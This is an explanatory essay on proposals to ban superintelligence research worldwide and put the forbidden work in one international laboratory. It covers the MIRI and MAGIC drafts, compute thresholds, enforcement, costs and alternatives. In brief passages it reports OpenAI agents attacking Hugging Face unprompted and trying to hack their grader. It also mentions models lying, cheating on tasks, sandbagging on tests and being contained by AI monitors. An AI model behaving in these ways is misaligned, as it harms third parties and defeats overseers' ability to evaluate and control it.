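# Banning AI research worldwide and giving the forbidden work to one secret international laboratory: how it would be done, and the dangers

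## What the proposals say and where they come from

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Several AI companies are openly trying to build it. A number of researchers and campaigners think that it could kill everyone, and they want governments to stop the work worldwide until somebody knows how to do it safely. In its fullest form the regime they describe has four parts:

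- An international ban on the research and the large computations that lead to ASI, so that no company or state gets there by racing the others.
- Criminal penalties, to deter individuals who would carry on regardless.
- A joint laboratory, which many states run together and which alone may continue the forbidden work, so that research on making such systems safe does not stop with everything else.
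- Force, from computer sabotage to air strikes, against a state or group that ignores the ban and that sanctions have failed to move.

No government has adopted this regime, and most authors propose only some of it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out a design for the laboratory but does not cover the law of enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of the ban, the penalties and the rules for using force, but does not include a laboratory. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about ASI.

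### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the model data, mostly text, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer (for example, the word that really came next), and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers call this first stage pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further with a smaller computation, for instance by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. Using the finished model, which is called inference, does not change the weights.

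These stages matter to anyone drafting a ban because limits on training come too late once a dangerous model exists (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025). Governments would then have to control inference, which means watching what people do with their chips from day to day. This is one reason the MIRI authors want an early halt.

Training also explains why alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend, is hard. Developers choose the data and the measure of success, and training finds weights that score well. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can set a particular goal by editing the weights afterwards, or say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

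AI progress comes from chips, algorithms and data. More chips allow a larger training run, and a run's size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. Computing speed can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, a ceiling that appears in several of the proposals, would take one H100 about 32 years at full speed, and a thousand of them about 12 days. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at half their rated speed the thousand chips would need a little over three weeks.

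Better algorithms and data get more out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that trend held for five years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 243, and a job that once took a thousand chips would take about four. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

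Chips are the easiest thing to control because they are expensive physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers. But a limit on chips alone gets weaker every year, so the MIRI draft forbids some research as well as some computations, even though research is much harder to count than chips.

### Pauses and bans

People who want to "stop AI" can mean different things. The mildest version slows the work down without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 six authors from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* proposed measures to spread the arrival of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

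A pause stops AI research for a time, but what it covers still has to be settled. The dw2 blog, under the title *a narrow path*, distinguishes between forbidding the specific steps that might bring about ASI and halting every general improvement in AI capability anywhere, for fear that some harmless-looking advance starts a slide towards ASI.

A ban on ASI alone forbids only the end product, which is hard to define. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, from ASI, which might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. That description gives an inspector nothing to measure. The MIRI draft defines ASI by what it could do, as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the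 destruction of humanity, but no one can safely test a finished system for that ability.

Most of the detailed proposals therefore ban frontier research, meaning the largest training runs and, in some texts, research that would make smaller runs equally powerful. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would also presume that developers who break its limits without authorisation are trying to build ASI. This avoids arguments about intentions, but it also means that a team with a modest aim could be treated as a threat to humanity.

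None of the main proposals would ban all AI research. Scher and colleagues want to keep existing chatbots running and expressly permit work on self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and other narrow applications.

The difference between a pause and a ban is smaller in these texts than it sounds. The MIRI draft amounts to a pause whose length depends on results. It has no end date, but it would lift the restrictions once alignment research had a years-long record of success and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse. This could take decades, according to the draft.

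### Inspectors, laboratories and secrecy

An enforcement body would inspect and monitor AI work without building AI itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities. A joint laboratory would build AI, with a monopoly on work that is a crime elsewhere. Its nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international authority.

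Some proposals keep the regulator and the laboratory apart. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) lists an agency to set standards and monitor compliance and, separately, a laboratory for joint research. It also sorts AI into tiers by risk. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody, including that laboratory, could develop systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

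*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) instead proposes a single agency, which states would negotiate after the treaty, to both enforce the cap and research highly powerful AI. The agency could lift the cap if it gained compelling evidence that it could build ASI safely. This avoids the need for a second organisation, but it lets one organisation police its competitors and then judge whether its own work is safe enough to proceed.

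"Secret" can also mean several things. A laboratory may keep its results confidential while everyone knows where it is and who works there. It may also be a closed site, with guards, vetted staff and computers that have no connection to the internet. The states behind it may even hide its existence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came close to this last kind of secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the US military kept the project's nature secret although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak.

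They cite it to show that large projects can keep secrets, yet their own consortium would be only partly secret. Its results would be confidential, its site would be closed, and employees who leaked could go to prison. But a public treaty would establish it, and any state could join.

A completely hidden laboratory seems hard to reconcile with an inspected ban. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run above a certain size, and the technical body must share everything it learns with both governments. The states keeping the ban would have to know who is exempt from it, because inspectors who found an unannounced laboratory full of chips would have good reason to treat it as a covert project, which is forbidden AI work that a state or group conceals.

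### From Dewey to the MIRI draft

The case for some such regime predates today's chatbots. Dewey (2015) argued in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if every AI project carries some risk of a sudden, fatal leap in ability, humanity's chance of survival shrinks with each new project. With an invented risk of 5% per project, the chance of surviving twenty projects is 36% (0.95²⁰). Making one project safe is not enough because the others go on, so somebody has to end the period of risk.

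Dewey found four classes of strategy that might do so:

- International coordination, in which states jointly restrain dangerous projects.
- A sovereign AI, meaning a system that acts on its own authority to prevent disaster.
- An AI-empowered project, whose human members use powerful AI to keep dangerous rivals from going ahead.
- Some other decisive technological advantage.

A ban is a form of international coordination. A joint laboratory would also start as international coordination, but if it built ASI, its members would hold the kind of power that Dewey's sovereign AI and AI-empowered project involve.

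Dobrev's undated *Initiative for Responsible Approach to Artificial Intelligence* is an early and much cruder scheme. The one-page proposal calls for an international agency whose permission anyone would need before trying to create AI, for the classification of research papers, and for an end to AI patents and sales.

Detailed designs appeared in the autumn of 2023, around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit. Hausenloy and colleagues published their proposal for the consortium in October. Andrea Miotti, one of its designers, then wrote two more papers with Akash Wasil. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combined the consortium with a worldwide cap on training compute that would exempt only the consortium, and added an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models already in use. The second paper, published in November, proposed the compute-cap treaty without the consortium's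 exemption and left the research agency to later talks.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) widened this into a three-phase plan. The first phase uses national measures to prevent ASI for 20 years, the second builds international institutions to keep the arrangement stable, and the third develops the science needed for powerful AI under human control. The plan includes a joint research project called GUARD and a ban on its competitors.

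By 2025 there were enough such texts to warrant a review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), and they had begun to diverge. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies on hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, backed by heavier legal liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, combines deterrence with nonproliferation. As Barnett and colleagues describe it, states would deter one another from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, and would try to keep the technology from rogue actors through export controls on hardware and tight security for model weights and algorithms.

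MIRI's text began as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The full report came out that November.

Campaigning since then has focused on the ban. In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI, the advocacy group that Miotti founded, asks countries to outlaw the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with precursors such as automated AI research, and to build from there towards a treaty. The plan does not mention a joint laboratory. Miotti (2026) was still calling for that treaty in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

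### Which proposal contains which part

| Proposal | Ban | Criminal penalties | Joint laboratory | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrev's initiative | Permit needed for any attempt to create AI | None stated | No | No |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, MAGIC | Yes, for everyone outside the consortium | Prison for staff who leak; none set for outsiders | Yes, closed but openly founded | No; export controls instead |
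| Miotti, compute-cap treaty | Yes | None stated | A research agency, after further talks | No; reports to the UN Security Council |
| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, for 20 years | Prohibitions and licensing | Yes, GUARD | None in Barnett and colleagues' summary |
| Scher and colleagues, MIRI draft | Yes, with no end date | Yes; each state enacts its own | No | Yes, as a last resort |

None of these texts combines all four parts with a laboratory whose existence is secret. Adding the MAGIC laboratory to the MIRI draft would come closest, but the two proposals differ in substance as well as wording.

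*A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a reader's reply to the compute-cap treaty on the forum LessWrong, argues that a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, whether in a company, an army or an international organisation. Exempting an international organisation would therefore allow the danger the cap is meant to prevent. Hausenloy and colleagues' answer is that their consortium would have no competitors, so it could begin with models no more capable than existing ones, look for safer designs, and stop if it could not prove them safe. That removes the pressure to hurry but does not supply the missing knowledge, and it depends on the staff and the member governments stopping when they should.

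Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the rival approaches and reject it for now, because in their view regulators and international bodies do not know how to align advanced AI either. They might accept one later, since their possible conditions for ending the ban include a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the laboratory should open when the ban begins or only once research still permitted under the ban has made its work much safer.

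## Deciding whether a ban is justified

A government that wants to ban the path to ASI has to accept five claims:

1. ASI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity.
2. Nobody will know how to align it by the time companies can build it.
3. One builder anywhere endangers everyone, so the ban must be worldwide.
4. A ban would delay ASI for long enough to matter.
5. The ban would do less harm than the danger it removes.

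Critics in the press mostly attack the first two. Some people who accept the first three still oppose an indefinite ban, because they doubt it would last or think a long delay would do too much harm.

### Could ASI kill everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares make the starkest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that ASI built with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction, whoever built it. Training may produce a system whose goals are only loosely related to what its developers rewarded. If that system were much more capable than humans, it could kill us without hating us. Scher and colleagues write that an AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

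In July 2026 the magazine Persuasion, which had published Miotti's call for a treaty a month earlier, ran a rebuttal by a veteran of the computer industry. The author rejects three assumptions behind the fear of AI, arguing first that intelligence is a loose judgement, like beauty, so it makes little sense to say that machines will become more intelligent than us. The author also argues that self-improvement cannot keep accelerating, because almost every real process levels off, and that machines do not spontaneously develop goals of their own.

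The danger from AI does not depend on intelligence being a single scale, though it is fair to doubt that it is one. A system that beats people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design would be dangerous whatever we called it. A levelling off in AI capabilities would help only if it happened at a safe level, and we cannot work out where it would happen from the general rule that growth stops somewhere.

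There is now some evidence against the idea that AI systems only pursue the goals people give them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. The incident was a long way from causing extinction, and Amodei notes that the damage was small, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic harm. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

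### Will anyone know how to align it in time?

Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. People can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Harder problems may appear only in systems so powerful that nobody could recover from a failure, so developers would be unable to learn from their mistakes as they usually do. Time may also be short. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, wrote that many experts expected superintelligence within five years.

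Some people inside the companies agree about the state of the science. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne compares developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the first nuclear test. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely, but nobody has a comparable calculation for ASI.

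Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time, but that they can learn a lot from today's. He thinks another year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

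Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also thinks that a year or two is too short. He expects that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Amodei's point about today's models can also support a ban. The MIRI draft keeps existing models running, so if they are as informative as he believes, researchers could keep studying them during the ban.

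The Persuasion rebuttal offers a different reassurance, that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. That helps if the written reasoning accurately describes what the model is doing. Models already lie to users at times, so it would be rash to assume that it does.

### Does the ban have to be worldwide?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Browne thinks every government should in principle be able to agree to a ban, since no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. Miotti cites the hole in the ozone layer as a precedent, because it stopped growing after countries acted together quickly. But manufacturers could sell substitutes for the gases that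 damaged the ozone layer, and military leaders did not expect those gases to give them an advantage in war.

*America First*, an essay on the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the ground that no other country can produce a frontier model. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project think that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer leaked algorithms. This is a good reason for the United States to slow down first, but a wider agreement is still needed, because a national pause can last only as long as the country's lead, and Lifland thinks the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown that safety requires.

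Amodei objects for another reason. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and his company, Anthropic, has argued that democracies must lead in AI. But a lead helps only if the leader can control what it builds, and if the first two claims are true, ASI from a democracy would kill everyone too.

### Is a 10% chance of extinction enough?

Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. They point out that governments already impose strict safety rules on technologies such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

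The figure is uncertain because it comes from surveys and personal estimates, as there are no past cases to count. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower chance. Globaia adds that the researchers' 10% covers no stated period, so nobody can convert it to a yearly risk and compare it with the limits that governments set for other hazards. Estimates from AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament can be converted, and the resulting yearly risk is about four times the limit for a single dam.

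Even with a firm estimate of 10%, a government would still need to know how much of the risk a ban would remove. If, to use invented numbers, a ban had a one-in-three chance of holding and would halve the risk if it held, it would cut a 10% risk by about 1.7 percentage points, to 8.3%. That would save about 130 million lives in expectation, but a war over enforcement or a reckless secret project could cancel the gain.

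So a 10% risk is enough to justify looking hard for a ban that works, but it isn't evidence that a particular ban would work. In practice, the decision depends mostly on the fourth and fifth claims.

### How much time would a ban buy?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote in 2025 that their restrictions would be technically sufficient to hold off ASI if governments adopted them then, but they were less sure about later. Someone might find a different way of building AI that needs far fewer chips, which would get around a system based on counting them. If current algorithms kept improving, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also admit it is hard to predict how well the measures against secret projects would work.

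Some of the most detailed doubts come from people who share MIRI's fears. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also sketches an indefinite shutdown in which, according to Hamamoto, an international agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2030 and research runs at least ten times slower than before. The project's researchers think a shutdown might even be better than their own plan, but they still recommend the slowdown. A shutdown could plausibly collapse into a new race within a decade or so, and alignment researchers would have made less progress by then because they had no stronger models to study.

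Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why such a deal might not last. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but they broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander also expects that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape inspectors. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that many chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so inspectors would have to find the project if the ban lasted much longer than that.

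The delay from a ban depends heavily on how long the ban lasts. Suppose, as a rough example, that ASI is three years away at full speed and that a ban slows research tenfold. If the ban holds, those three years of work will take thirty. If it collapses after ten years, developers will have done one year's work and will need two more years at full speed, so ASI will arrive in year twelve. The ban will then have delayed ASI by nine years instead of twenty-seven, or by less if states stockpiled chips during the ban. Nine years could still save everyone if alignment researchers used the time well.

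Nobody has tried a ban like this, so the tenfold figure is a guess. A better estimate would need evidence about enforcement, such as how many chips inspectors would miss and how fast people would improve algorithms once doing so was a crime.

### What would the delay cost?

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan has drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The powers used to enforce the ban could also help an authoritarian government. But they think racing to ASI would be riskier overall and would carry a far greater danger of authoritarian rule, since whoever controlled an aligned ASI might hold unrivalled power.

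The largest loss from a ban may be in medicine. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and says his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, and a ban delayed it by ten years, 200 million more people would die. To make up for that, the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 7.5%. The ban in the earlier example lowered the risk by only 1.7 points, which would not be enough.

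These figures probably understate the case for a ban. The MIRI draft permits narrow medical AI, so some of the cures would still be developed under a ban. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a ban for a much smaller reduction in risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

Lost growth is even harder to estimate. Hamamoto reports that *AI 2040* has the economy growing by about 50% in 2032, even with AI development slowed down. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that such a rate is realistically achievable, and says that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. If he is right, the economic cost of waiting is much smaller than enthusiasts suppose.

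AI might also protect us from other disasters. The Persuasion rebuttal mentions asteroids, climate change and mass starvation, and points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence, and biological weapons may be one example. A vaccine project might also need only the kinds of specialised AI that the ban allows. This objection is therefore stronger against stopping all AI than against the proposals being offered to governments.

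Alexander takes the other disasters seriously, but he worries much less about a nuclear war or engineered pandemic in the next five years than about AI. If alignment research goes well, each year of delay lowers the danger from AI while the other dangers add up, until waiting does more harm than good. He thinks that point would come after decades, not centuries.

### The alternatives to a ban

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four courses of action. Countries could build the means to halt AI development and then probably use them. The United States could run a national project to build advanced AI first and control it worldwide. Governments could take a light touch and leave most decisions to companies. Or states could keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. The team rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe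 under each:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. The ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt. The top row describes a halt that countries have already put in place, and the team lists the difficulty of achieving one as a separate drawback.

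Licensing would let companies continue as long as a regulator approved. The Persuasion rebuttal favours something like this, with independent experts who monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Lifland also supports Amodei's proposal to let government block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. These proposals depend on regulators recognising a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues say there is no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and MIRI's *Summary* of the four courses warns that models may deliberately do badly on tests.

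Amodei prefers to slow AI progress without stopping it. His September essay proposes three steps: companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments then seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties.

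In November Amodei added a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day trial version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company continued it. A regulator could lengthen the wait, but waits of these lengths would not provide even the year or two of delay that Amodei wants.

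The AI Futures Project's slowdown is far more ambitious. It would track the world's chips, put inspectors in data centres and pause training at the start, so it needs much of the same enforcement as a ban. Hamamoto reports Lifland's rough estimates that humanity has a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under this plan, and a 25% chance if companies simply race. But the project's researchers think governments have only a 3% to 15% chance of adopting it.

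A national project depends on one country keeping its lead long enough to solve alignment, without provoking a war. MIRI thinks even a clear winner would soon lose power to its own AI. Deterrence depends on states being able to see one another's projects and stop them before they become dangerous.

Another hope is that AI could do the alignment research, which might make a short pause long enough. Anthropic is working on this, and OpenAI had a team for it that has since disbanded. Scher and colleagues see two difficulties. Early human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The early systems may also be misaligned, and researchers would then need a way to get honest work out of them.

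*AI 2040* tries to get round this problem by pausing at the level of the best human experts. AIs would then work on alignment in guarded data centres, monitored by AIs from other companies and countries. The data centres' connections would be so slow that stealing a model's weights over the network would take decades. Alexander admits that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the plan works only if developers stop at that level. A joint laboratory could try the same thing under a ban, without pressure from competitors, but its staff would face the same temptation to build a slightly more capable AI when the research got stuck.

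## Drawing the line between permitted and forbidden AI work

A company needs to know whether a project is legal before starting it. A treaty could draw the line by what the finished AI could do, how much computation goes into training it, how many chips are in one place, or which techniques the developers use. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested another measure, how well a model predicts text. Each of these fails in some cases, so the detailed drafts combine several.

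### Capability

The MIRI draft bans the dangerous ability itself, defining ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A full test for that ability would mean letting the system try. Examiners could instead ask it for a plan on an isolated computer, but the system might hide its ability by giving a poor plan, and human experts might be unable to tell whether a very clever plan would work. The test would also come too late, because the weights would already exist, so thieves could copy them or the system could act on its own.

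Regulators would therefore have to predict a model's abilities before anyone trained it. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit based on abilities, but they say nobody can make such predictions with confidence. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's researchers had been giving their models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when they switched to a stronger model, which began to produce groundbreaking results. If a treaty had forbidden AI that could do mathematics at that level, OpenAI would have broken it before anyone there knew.

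So drafters fall back on proxies, which are things that inspectors can measure in advance and that tend to go with dangerous abilities.

### Training compute

The main proxy is the number of operations in a training run. It is fairly easy to define and measure, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Scher and colleagues propose these limits:

| Size of training run | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s at half speed |
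|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | 15 days to 4 years |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over 5 months |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over 4 years |

Sixteen H100s at half their rated speed do about 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second (16 × 989 trillion × 0.5), so 10^24 operations would take them about 126 million seconds, or four years. Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their rule counts 8-bit operations as full operations, despite their lower precision.

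The count covers everything that changes the weights, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program rewards its successes. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to models that already exist when the treaty begins. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those published models, but think governments can stop anyone from changing them much.

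Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level they thought dangerous with the algorithms of 2025, leaving some room for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Scrapping models would be harder to verify than scrapping ships, because a government has no way to check that every copy of a published model is gone.

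*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with Akash Wasil two years earlier, has the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, called the Moratorium Threshold. It adds a Danger Threshold at 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 35 hours. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the two thresholds must show that they are following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. The treaty also bans AGI and ASI by name, whatever their size, and lets each state add stricter rules, for example on test scores.

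The 2023 text requires states to ban possessing or using systems above the ceiling, as well as developing them, so today it would outlaw the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues would leave in use. It also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its operations count.

### Clusters and techniques

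A limit on FLOP is no use if a developer can train in secret indefinitely, so the MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Inspectors may never find a smaller cluster, but it would take years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit by accident. The limit is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book, as acknowledged in a footnote to *Article II* of the version of the draft that accompanied it.

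Developers might try to get around this by linking many small clusters. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work on the same job. They also cap the cluster's total memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, to make training across scattered sites harder.

The remaining proxy is the technique used. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would keep a list of approved methods, and any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. Inspectors would read the training code before the run began. The list would cover network design, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the ways of choosing and generating data. It would not cover prompting (changing the instructions given to a finished model), because prompting does not change the weights.

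With a whitelist, unlike a list of banned methods, regulators don't have to foresee what someone will invent. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. But the whitelist applies only to runs that inspectors see. If someone found a way to build powerful AI with less than 10^22 FLOP, neither the whitelist nor the FLOP limits would stop them. Scher and colleagues say that the agreement would then need rewriting and might be much harder to enforce.

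### How recent models compare with the ban line

MIRI's limit on training compute was already low when MIRI set it, and would have made three well-known models illegal to train. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor R1 took about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

More recent models are much more capable, but some did not need far more computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed most of them. The models under that ceiling took at most a hundred times as much computation as the MIRI draft allows, and perhaps only a few times as much. A government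 that wants to stop development at today's level cannot just set the limit at the size of the largest recent run.

### How fast the line decays

A fixed limit on computation permits more capable models every year as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given job falls to a third each year, or to a 27th after three years. A job that would have taken 16 H100s four years would then take about 54 days on the same chips. A hidden cluster of that size might be harmless when the treaty begins, but three years later its owners could train a forbidden kind of model in less than two months.

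Training DeepSeek-V3 took three times the permitted computation, so after one year of such progress a developer could match it without exceeding the limit. After a little over five years, 10^22 FLOP would be enough, and the developer would not need permission.

Most estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three. The research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold, and Amodei guessed about fourfold.

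Patel and Han (2026) got a lower figure from a direct experiment. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. However, their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and some improvements may matter more at larger sizes. The result is also a reason to keep data methods on the whitelist, since a list of model designs alone would miss most of the progress.

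People outside the big companies can also weaken the limit by finding ways to train models with less computation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. In the roughly two years since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement. Each one per cent of the improvement took about 16 hours of work. Some of their tricks work only for that model, and some save time without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP is smaller than 33-fold.

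The table shows how long 16 H100s would need, at different rates of progress, for the job that now takes them four years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 3-fold | 16 months | 5 months | 54 days |
| 4-fold | 1 year | 3 months | 23 days |
| 9-fold | 5 months | 18 days | 2 days |

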